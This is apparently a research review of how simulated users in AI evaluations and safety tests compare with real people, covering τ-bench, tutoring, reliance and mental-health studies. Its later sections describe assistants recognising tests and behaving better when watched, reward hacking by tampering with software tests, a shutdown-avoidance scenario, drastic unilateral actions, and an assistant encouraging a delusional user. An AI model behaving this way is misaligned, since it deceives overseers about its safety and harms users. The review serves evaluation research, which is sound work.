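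The averages show no sign that self-play inflated the score either. GPT-4o scored only 0.8 points higher with itself as the user than with Sonnet 3.7, a difference well within chance, and 3.6 points lower than its average with the three unrelated users. However, the experiment tested only one assistant, and GPT-4o may be a demanding customer for every assistant.

The swap and the human results together suggest that replacing a related user with an unrelated one could make a test less accurate. Self-play overstated the assistant's success with Americans by about 5 points on the 18 tasks. If Sonnet 4.5 was also the easier user on those tasks, using it as the user would have overstated success by more.

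### Behaving like people and getting the same results

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 Americans on 165 τ-bench tasks, including airline bookings and retail. GPT-5.2 was the assistant. Three separate groups of people covered every task, so the researchers could also measure how much the groups differed from one another.

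As simulated users, most of the general-purpose models made the assistant look more capable than it was with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with a simulated user. The next table shows some differences in behaviour, as percentages of the user's messages.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3 | 49.0 |
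| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Changes strategy or asks for an alternative | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, a person playing a customer who wanted to return an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when the assistant asked for identification, and was "not sure" which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, given the same brief, answered in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. In another task, the assistant opened the wrong airline booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while the simulated customer apologised and suggested something else for the assistant to do.

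The human success rate may be too high. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instructions well enough. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Screening removes people who were careless or trying to cheat, but it may also remove some who misread a task, as real customers do.

To score behaviour, the researchers compared the simulated and human rates on each measure:

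$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

where $M$ is the simulated user's rate and $H$ the human rate. Identical rates score 100, and GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48. The table below averages their scores for communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. It sets these averages beside the calibration error, this time calculated with difficulty levels that did not depend on any single simulated user.

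| User | Average behaviour score | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 33.9 |
| UserLM | 55 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 8.1 |

How closely a simulated user behaved like people was almost unrelated to how closely the success rate it produced matched theirs. Across all 31 simulated users, the rank correlation was only about 0.1, although chance differences in the calibration errors would weaken any real relationship. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the least human-like, yet its results matched people's about as closely as one group of people matched another. GPT-5.1 was among the most human-like but had one of the larger calibration errors.

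This is favourable evidence for some simulated users. The overall difference in success rate can't exceed the calibration error, so using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the user can't have raised or lowered the assistant's overall success rate by more than about 8 points. The model's unusual habits may not have affected what this assistant had difficulty with, or their effects may have cancelled out. In either case, the same simulated user could be much less accurate with another assistant.

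Stronger models were not reliably more faithful. Zhou and colleagues combined the behaviour scores, the calibration error and the accuracy of the users' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer GPT models tended to score higher, but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The six Claude models ranked 16th or lower. Their ranks are a poor guide to the Claude models that now play users in safety tests, since the experts who chose the simulated user for ImpactBench found the newer Claude Sonnet 5 the most realistic of six candidates.

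The specialised models did poorly too. UserLM, which had come closest to people in most comparisons with chat records, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent on τ-bench. With all four specialised models, the assistant succeeded less often than it did with human users. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

A smaller check roughly tests whether models play less lifelike users when the assistant comes from their own family. Three GPT models and two Gemini models played the user again with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant. Applying the formula for $\gamma$ to the index gives same-family pairings an advantage of about 1 point out of 100, so if anything, the simulated users were slightly more human-like with an assistant from their own family. The effect is too small to mean much, and the human reference came only from conversations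 with GPT-5.2.

Simulated users can rate the assistant differently than people do. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. This kind of bias would directly affect the results of a test like *EIBench*, where the model playing the user also produces the numbers used to calculate the score.

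People's own opinions are also an unreliable reference. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the check being too rigid, since it accepts only one correct final state. But a customer may also leave satisfied without noticing that the assistant changed the wrong item, and a father may be grateful for advice without realising it is dangerous.

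### How well do simulated users rank assistants?

The results are better when a test only has to rank assistants. Dou and colleagues compared simulated users with the people who had held 909 tutoring and writing conversations. For each task, they split the results into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty or document type, then correlated the ratings from simulated conversations with people's own ratings. A prompted GPT-4o user reached a rank correlation of 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. Adding a profile of the original person raised these to 0.77 and 0.70.

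Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge, which was also GPT-4o. When it graded the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Replacing the people with simulated users therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.06 in tutoring and 0.19 in writing. The drop due to simulation alone is probably smaller, since a second person with the same task would also have had a different conversation. In more than a third of the 34 cases where two people discussed the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one of them reached the right answer.

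These correlations may not hold for assistants that are close in quality. The nine assistants ranged from GPT-4o to much smaller models, and people gave most of them similar ratings for writing. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulated users to compare 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for the writing conversations. With scores this close, even a small effect from the simulated user and assistant sharing a model family could change most of the ranking.

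The study checked for self-bias only in the judges. Five models graded human conversations, and none favoured its own replies. A simulated user could still make the conversation easier for a related assistant. In the later comparison, GPT-4o played every mathematics student, and GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o received the three highest ratings for those conversations. They may have been better tutors, since people had also rated GPT-4o the best tutor of the original nine assistants.

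Changing which model played the user made little difference to agreement with people. In tutoring, GPT-4o scored 0.77 and three other models scored about 0.73. In writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 0.74, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.71.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to replicate a human study called Rel-A.I. and found that a ranking can be good even when the rates are very inaccurate. In Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a quiz question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI sounded very sure, fairly sure or unsure. Reliance matters for safety because a person who relies on a confident wrong answer may be harmed.

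Qwen 72B, one of the models that stood in for the participants, ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people did (correlation 0.87), but its rates of reliance differed from theirs by 30.9 percentage points on average. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 points. Phi 3.5 relied on 69.3% of the uncertain answers about law, whereas people relied on 7.3%.

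Even the 0.87 is less impressive than it looks, because people relied on at least 83% of the very sure answers and at most 15% of the unsure ones, so almost any sensible rule would get most of the order right. A rule that used only the average human rate for each kind of wording, whatever the subject, reached 0.94. Wang and Hu fitted that rule to the human results, so the comparison is not fair, but it does show that the ranking was easy.

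The differences between subjects were much harder to reproduce. Mistral Small's estimates of them were off by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.6 points for assuming no differences. Wang and Hu estimate that using a second group of 50 people would have given an error of about 3.5 points. They tested fairly old open models on single decisions, so newer models may do better.

### Clinicians and simulated patients

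For suicide risk, the most detailed check of simulated users comes from VERA-MH, an open-source safety test developed at the mental-health company Spring Health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians employed by the company reviewed 90 simulated conversations. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played the same ten people, talking as each person to three assistants: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

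The clinicians rated, from 1 to 5, how convincing each user was as someone with mental-health concerns and how realistically the user communicated.

| Simulated user | Presentation | Way of communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 3.61 | 3.21 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | 2.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.32 | 2.52 |
| All | 3.43 | 2.89 |

In informal comments, the clinicians described repetition as the simulated users' least realistic habit. The simulated users also often failed to convey what their briefs specified. The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the brief 71.6% of the time. Nearly all the mismatches were by one level, and in 90% of them the clinicians rated the risk lower than intended.

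The results for disclosure were much worse. Each brief specified whether the person should reveal suicidal thoughts readily, moderately or reluctantly, and the clinicians' impression matched it in only 36.5% of ratings, when picking a level at random would match about a third of the time. Clinicians may disagree about what counts as moderate disclosure, which would lower the figure even if the users followed their briefs. But a tester can't assume that a user told to be guarded will be, and guarded users' risk is the hardest for a chatbot to detect.

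The mismatches went almost equally in both directions, so they don't show that simulated users always reveal too much. Some of the assistant's failures were still visible despite the simulated users' faults. The clinicians rated the assistant's behaviour as potentially very harmful in 23.9% of their judgments. The most common problem the GPT-4o judge identified, in half the conversations, was that the assistant failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

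The stronger result is that the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77. This supports using a model to grade the conversations, but it can't show that people in crisis would have had similar conversations.

Bentley and colleagues don't report safety scores for each simulated user, so readers can't link the differences in realism to differences in scores. Their set-up contains the pairings needed to estimate a family effect, and the conversations and ratings are public. But each pairing has only ten conversations, so if half of them contained a serious failure, the standard error of $\gamma$ would be about 16 percentage points.

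The realism ratings are also hard to interpret. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, warn against drawing conclusions from them because nobody has established what a realistic conversation of this kind looks like. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people tend to be more direct with a chatbot, so a message that seems too blunt to a clinician could be typical of chatbot conversations.

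Early versions of the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions. The simulated users now write less than the chatbots, and Belli and colleagues take this as a sign that the new instructions worked. The simulated users still average about 60 words per message. In the conversations Dou collected, people averaged 16 words when discussing mathematics and 33 when working on a document. Someone in distress may well write more, but measuring how much more would require messages from people in distress.

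The current version has 100 personas instead of ten. Belli and colleagues estimate that a full evaluation of one assistant costs about $220 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as the users, so a crossed design with a Claude and a GPT assistant would cost about $440.

The results of another clinical test depend much more on the simulated patient. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tested six AI therapists, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, in 369 sessions with 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play every patient because of its reasoning and because they could adjust its safety filters to allow talk of suicide and drug use. Since no other model played the patients, the results can't show whether this choice helped the Gemini therapist.

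After each message from the therapist, the patient model updates ten numbers for states such as hopelessness and craving, then writes its reply. It also rates its relationship with the therapist. Between sessions, a model describes the patient's week and decides whether the patient relapsed, dropped out or attempted suicide. A patient model that shared the therapist's assumptions about good therapy could therefore improve the result in several ways, by responding warmly, reporting less hopelessness and having a better week.

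Steenstra and colleagues describe the 15 patients as clinically validated. Nine people, including mental-health professionals, AI engineers and policy experts, evaluated the dashboard that presents the results. Reviewers can judge whether a patient is believable and whether a decline makes sense, but they can't tell from a transcript whether a real patient would have declined after the same session.

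The researchers simulated patients because a person acting as a patient will not relapse if the therapist is dismissive, so role-play can't reveal harm that develops after the conversation. The same limitation applies to experiments with live participants. The shoppers in the τ-bench studies were also acting, and had no money or purchase at stake. But a simulated patient's relapse is only a model's prediction, and checking it would require following real patients after they used the chatbot.

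## Experiments that change how the simulated user behaves

A simulated user differs from a person in many ways, so comparing the two rarely shows which difference changed an assistant's score. Researchers can isolate one difference by changing a single habit of the simulated user and keeping the rest of the test the same.

### Ten planted faults

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the tools that researchers use to rate simulated users. They planted ten known faults in a simulated user, one at a time, and checked whether each tool gave the user a lower score.

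The researchers started from records of real people working with AI assistants on projects such as websites, games and videos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised each person's goal, requirements, manner and conditions for stopping. In the control replay, GPT-5.6 Terra played that person with a new assistant, beginning with the person's own first message and files. For the perturbed replay, the researchers changed one part of the simulated user's set-up and ran the same opening again with a fresh copy of the same assistant.

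Two of the faults changed what the user wanted, by altering the goal or deleting the requirements. Three changed the user's manner, by giving it a different writing style, a different language, or the habits of a fellow programmer who diagnoses bugs for the assistant. Two changed the pace, by making the user stop early or state every requirement in the first two messages. The other three distorted the user's judgment of the assistant's work, by making the user approve broken work, stay dissatisfied whatever the assistant did, or favour one assistant by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback.

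Zhou and colleagues tried four existing evaluation suites on the ten faults. SimulatorArena, by Dou and colleagues, detected six. VISTA, which checks whether a user stays consistent with its brief, detected five. SWE-Together, which checks whether a simulated developer still asks for what the real developer wanted, detected six. The behaviour index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. All four missed the favouritism. A new suite by Zhou and colleagues detected all ten, but they had designed both the suite and the faults.

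### Why four suites missed the favouritism

The simulated user who favoured one assistant kept the same goal, requirements and writing style. Each conversation looked normal by itself, and the only fault was that the user treated one assistant differently from the others. Existing suites mostly score conversations one at a time or pool behaviour across all the assistants, so they don't compare how the user treats each one.

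Some measures scored the biased user better than the control. SimulatorArena's detector, which is meant to distinguish simulated users from people, classified the biased user as a machine about 20 percentage points less often than the control. Human raters who compared a control replay with a perturbed one identified the favouritism 53% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

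The new suite detected favouritism by ranking the assistants. A judge model labels each of the user's reactions, and each assistant gets a satisfaction score:

$$\frac{N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{stop}}$ counts the times the user ended the session, and $N_{\text{all}}$ also includes neutral reactions, such as asking for something extra. The suite then uses Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the resulting ranking agrees with one based on real users' reactions. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of assistants that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

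Favouritism lowered $\tau$ by 0.04 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.08. This is a small fall, although Zhou and colleagues describe the changes in the favoured assistants' scores and ranks as substantial. They compared simulators using nine assistants, which form 36 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes $\tau$ by 0.056, more than the average effect. For the ranking based on SimulatorArena's ratings of the assistants, $\tau$ fell by 0.03, but the interval just reached zero.

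Agreement between rankings can miss favouritism, because an assistant that already ranks first can't rise any further. Favouritism can even make the ranking more accurate if the simulated user would otherwise underrate the assistant it favours.

The researchers also varied how often the favouritism occurred. The next table shows how well the best measure in each suite separated sets of conversations with favouritism from sets without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

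| Suite | Favouritism in 10% of the favoured assistant's conversations | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| SimulatorArena | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| VISTA | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SWE-Together | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Sim2Real | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

### Favouritism that nobody planted

If a simulated user goes easy on a model from its own family without being told to, the effect is probably weaker than when it is explicitly told to excuse that model's errors. The results may therefore be closer to the 10% column than the 100% column, and in the 10% column even the best measure was barely better than guessing. Reading transcripts also seems unlikely to reveal this leniency.

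The ranking method also needs real users' opinions of the same assistants. Zhou and colleagues had about 1,000 real sessions per assistant when they compared simulators, but a tester is unlikely to have that many conversations between each assistant and people in a suicidal crisis. A tester can use a crossed design to look for favouritism without real users' opinions. The tester could first check that the design is sensitive enough by planting some favouritism and seeing whether $\gamma$ rises. For example, a simulated user played by Claude could be told to go easy on Claude assistants in a tenth of the conversations.

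The brief could also introduce favouritism. One real user in the study asked for accurate speech software that would run on an ordinary processor, and the assistant picked two programs. The model that summarised the conversation then listed them as the user's requirements. An assistant from the same family as the original one might well pick the same programs, and so satisfy a requirement that the user never had.

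An ordinary simulated user may also fail to notice that one assistant did better than another. In one pair of control replays, the user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant made the image files, and the other only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Some measures give this leniency higher scores. When the simulated user approved broken work in every conversation, all of VISTA's measures almost always scored it above the control. The problem was milder in the new suite, whose average score for how closely a group of simulated users resembles real ones tended to rise when the fault affected 10% to 50% of conversations. This may be because the ordinary simulated user criticises more than people do, so a few undeserved approvals bring the average closer to the human one. A developer who chose a simulated user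 by such scores might end up with one that lets bad answers pass.

Among six simulators, one based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved most like real users overall, but its ranking of the assistants agreed with real users' ranking at only 0.44. SimulatorArena's method, with the smaller GPT-5 mini as the user, reached 0.67.

### Therapy clients who resist

Other researchers make the simulated user more like a person, often by making it less cooperative. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated therapy client called ResistClient. In therapy, resistance means that clients avoid or limit what they tell the counsellor because talking about it makes them uncomfortable or anxious.

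The training data came from 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions. Clients in such collections are unusually compliant, partly because curators remove difficult exchanges to protect privacy. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 find counsellor remarks likely to provoke the client and rewrite the client's next few replies to show resistance. They trained a small Qwen model on the result. In a second stage, the model learned to reason about the client's background, the current moment and how to react before replying. Counsellors graded the reasoning and the replies, and the training rewarded replies that fitted the reasoning.

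With only a prompt, the same Qwen model resisted too often and at the wrong moments. Its precision, the share of its resistance that matched the reference conversations, was 37%, compared with 59% for a prompted GPT-5.1 and 70% for ResistClient. ResistClient had an advantage because it was trained on the data set that the reference conversations came from.

The researchers also ran full sessions between four simulated clients and one AI counsellor, SoulChat2.0. Counsellors rated the clients' realism and consistency from 0 to 3.

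| Simulated client | Cooperative replies (%) | Turns per session | Realism | Consistency with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ, profile only | 87.94 | 11.24 | 1.87 | 1.32 |
| AnnaAgent, random emotions added | 78.62 | 12.65 | 1.95 | 1.60 |
| Profile with low receptivity | 62.33 | 16.67 | 2.01 | 1.83 |
| ResistClient | 60.84 | 17.88 | 2.39 | 1.75 |

ResistClient and the low-receptivity client cooperated about equally often, but ResistClient seemed more realistic. According to Liu and colleagues, the low-receptivity client kept repeating the same kind of reluctance. A tester who matched only the human rate of resistance could therefore still have an unrealistic simulated user, as Huang found with pushback.

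The change also made sessions longer. The same AI counsellor averaged 17.88 turns with ResistClient and 11.24 with the profile-only client before a moderator model ended the session. Longer sessions aren't necessarily worse, but they give the assistant more chances to make a mistake.

Liu and colleagues then tested eight assistants with ResistClient, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The client resisted in 38% to 52% of its replies, and counsellors rated the assistants' handling of resistance between 1.61 and 2.14 out of 3. Not all eight assistants were also tested with a more compliant client, so the ratings don't show how much resistance lowered their scores or whether it changed their order. Only four counsellors took part in the whole project.

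### Users who hold back facts

The frightened father doesn't mention the cold syrup, though he isn't hostile. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite habit in their unaltered simulated users. One real user wanted a website for finding rented homes in Kenya. He or she mentioned the site's name and the need for a back end in the third message, and plans for putting it online later. The simulated user gave the name, the programming tools and the plans in its first answer to a question, so the assistant never had to ask for them.

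When the researchers planted this fault, early disclosure, the new suite and all the existing ones except Sim2Real detected it. Human raters scored exactly 50%, so the experts who review simulated users for safety tests might miss it too. Missing it matters because early disclosure can raise an assistant's score, as it did in the complaint tests by Ng and colleagues. The companion tests by Liu, He and colleagues suggest the same effect.

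*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who are at first unaware of some of their own problems. One model, the Observer, maps a person's thoughts, emotions, behaviours, physical sensations and circumstances as a network, with arrows showing which ones cause or reinforce others. For example, anxiety may lead someone to avoid talking about their struggles, which deepens their isolation and makes the anxiety worse. A second model, the Actor, writes the person's messages. Between 1% and 16% of the arrows start out hidden, and the conversation may reveal them.

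To train the Actor, the researchers had the Observer read each finished conversation and redraw the network from it. They preferred the conversations from which the Observer recovered the original network most accurately. This method rewards behaviour that fits the psychological description without requiring any particular wording, but it can't show that the description is true of real patients.

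Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each described a patient, then interviewed four simulators playing that patient for about 15 minutes each. Of the four, SimAI had the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and for resembling someone who seeks help (4.47). One evaluator praised the short, exhausted answers of a severely depressed patient, such as "Numb" and "Not sure". But a more realistic simulated user can also be easier to deal with, as SimAI scored 3.63 for challenging the interviewer, compared with 3.90 for the best alternative. It also scored lower for staying in role, at 3.87 compared with 4.47.

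### Safety tests with SimAI's users

Li and colleagues then used 42 simulated users to test how three assistants respond to delusional thinking in long conversations. They inserted earlier exchanges into each conversation so that the assistant joined when it was already far along. In one, the user believed that a "watcher" inside him was his true self and that the person he had been was no longer necessary. GPT-4o told him to "take that step".

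Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score and the highest safety score, GPT-4o had the highest risk, and Gemini 3 Pro came between them. SimAI's Actor is a Qwen model, so all three pairings were cross-family and Claude's lead can't come from being paired with a simulated user that is also Claude. GPT models helped create the training data, but GPT-4o, the oldest of the three assistants, gained no obvious advantage from this.

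The safety test shows that SimAI's users can expose serious failures. It didn't repeat the conversations with a less realistic simulator, so it doesn't show whether the users' realism changed the scores. The inserted exchanges may also have contributed as much to the failures as the simulated user did.

### Limiting what a simulated user works out

Some simulated users show more knowledge or better reasoning than the person they play would have. For example, Huang's simulated user, GPT-6 Luna, corrected beliefs it was supposed to hold. Instructing the model to make decisions as hurriedly and imperfectly as people do might fix this.

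Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested this approach on 12 models with 30 tests based on 15 studies of people's attitudes and behavior around online security and privacy. In one of the original experiments, people disclosed more sensitive information when they could control which answers would be published, although control might be expected to make them more careful. The researchers told the simulated participants to use limited attention and to weigh the loss of privacy against the benefit they perceived. These instructions improved the scores with all four methods of writing personas.

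Across all the tests, the models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and larger or newer models weren't reliably better. With the new instructions, some behaviour tests scored above 95. Those high scores need careful interpretation. The score $s$ for a behaviour test depends on $r$, the rate of the behaviour in one condition divided by the rate in the other. When the effect is in the right direction and $r$ is no more than 100,

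$$s = 50 + 50\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}$$

If 70% of simulated people disclose something on a casual website and 50% do so on a formal one, $r$ is 1.4 and the score is about 54. A score above 95 requires an $r$ above 63. The score rises with the strength of the effect in the right direction, regardless of how strong the effect is in real people, so a near-perfect score may mean that the simulated people overreacted.

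Li and colleagues had the models answer questionnaires and choose actions in described situations, without testing an assistant. If the instruction also works in conversation, it might make a simulated father read only half of the assistant's question. It wouldn't necessarily make him use a kitchen spoon, because the model's assumptions about parents could stay the same.

### Making an audit look real

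An unconvincing simulated user can also inflate a safety score, because the assistant may recognize the test and behave better than it would with a person. Anthropic added a realism classifier to reduce this risk in version 2.0 of Petri, the tool in which an auditor model plays the user. The classifier is a model that reviews each of the auditor's moves before the assistant receives it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible.

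Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clue that a conversation is a test. Some come from the task itself, such as giving the assistant unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would change what the test measures. Others come from poor simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tools that give inconsistent results. The classifier is meant to remove only the second kind. Anthropic also rewrote many of the scenarios by hand.

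For Claude models, the classifier and the new scenarios together reduced the rate at which the assistant showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%. Most assistants misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests this was because the temptations had become less obvious and some assistants missed them. A more realistic test can therefore produce a better safety score by making the danger harder to notice.

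In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism more directly. They showed a judge model a test transcript beside a transcript of real use and asked which looked more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test, so it would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

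The main experiment tested for reward hacking, which here means tampering with a software test instead of fixing the program. The simulated user asked the assistant to make a failing test pass without changing it, but one of the test's conditions was impossible to meet. With ordinary Petri, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. When the auditor could copy from real system prompts, tools and program code, it rose to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly.

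This is weak evidence that realism makes no difference, because the experiment had only 50 audits for each set-up. If the assistant hacked in 20% of audits, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between set-ups only if that difference was at least about 22 percentage points. In a repeat with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, more realistic audits produced slightly more reward hacking, though the estimates were very uncertain.

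The experiment also changed the software environment much more than the user. The added material contained no examples of how people write, although the judge mentioned unrealistic user behaviour less often. Kissane and colleagues separately tried to improve the user's messages in tests for sycophancy by giving the auditor WildChat examples of people in unusual or vulnerable situations, but this didn't make its opening messages much more convincing.

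Sometimes the subject of a conversation affects its realism more than the details do. In one scenario, the assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. This scenario's realism win rate was near zero even with real material, and reached 15.0% only after the researchers rewrote the scenario. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also tended to mistake real WildChat conversations for tests if they involved harmful requests. An assistant may therefore suspect a test when a real person talks about suicide, even if the messages sound natural.

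*Measuring and improving* used real material to improve the setting. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) went further by running the assistant inside coding software that customers use, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still wrote the user's messages. This made audits harder to distinguish from real use but had little effect on how often the assistant misbehaved.

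The same study changed the auditor's messages through a method called critique refinement. The auditor drafts a message, the assistant under test criticises its realism, and the auditor revises it. The assistant then picks the most realistic version. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and all three mentioned much less often that they were being tested. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5.

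The Claude results fit the claim that unrealistic users make assistants look safer, but the GPT-5.5 result doesn't. The revised messages were less blunt and more gradual, which may have made the Claude models easier to persuade and the requests to GPT-5.5 less harmful. With a similar amount of computing power, letting the auditor try more approaches produced worse behaviour from the two Claude models than making the user more realistic did, so realism wasn't the most efficient way to find failures.

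None of these measures of realism would detect behavior that the simulated user leaves out. An audit could reach a win rate of 50% and still omit the user moves on which the assistant fails.

### Does an assistant recognise a related user?

An assistant might be better at recognising a simulated user from its own model family, because the style is familiar, or worse, because the messages don't stand out as artificial. If it is better at this, test awareness could inflate same-family scores even when the simulated user is demanding.

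Kissane and colleagues come closest to testing this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited itself ten times and DeepSeek V3.2 ten times, and both models then judged how realistic the transcripts were. The judges differed greatly in how well they spotted the tests, but it made little difference which model had been audited. Because Claude was always the auditor, the gap between the judges could come either from one judge being the same model as the auditor or from a general difference in skill at spotting tests.

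A second auditor from the DeepSeek family would help separate the two explanations. Each model would judge transcripts from both auditors, and the formula for $\gamma$ would show whether models detect auditors from their own family more or less often than their general skill predicts. This would still measure only what a judge notices when it is looking for a test. An assistant may not be looking for one during a conversation, and it has no real transcript to compare against.

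Models from different developers also seem to use different clues to identify tests. Gemini 3 Pro was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to misclassify real conversations about harmful or unusual subjects as tests. A tester who used only a Claude judge to improve a simulated user would remove the clues that Claude detects, but might leave others that a Gemini assistant would detect.

Critique refinement has a similar weakness. The assistant under test criticises drafts of the messages it will receive, so its assumptions can shape the simulated user even when the auditor comes from another model family. For example, if the assistant assumes that parents measure medicine with a syringe, it may criticise a message that mentions a kitchen spoon as unrealistic, and the auditor may then remove that detail.
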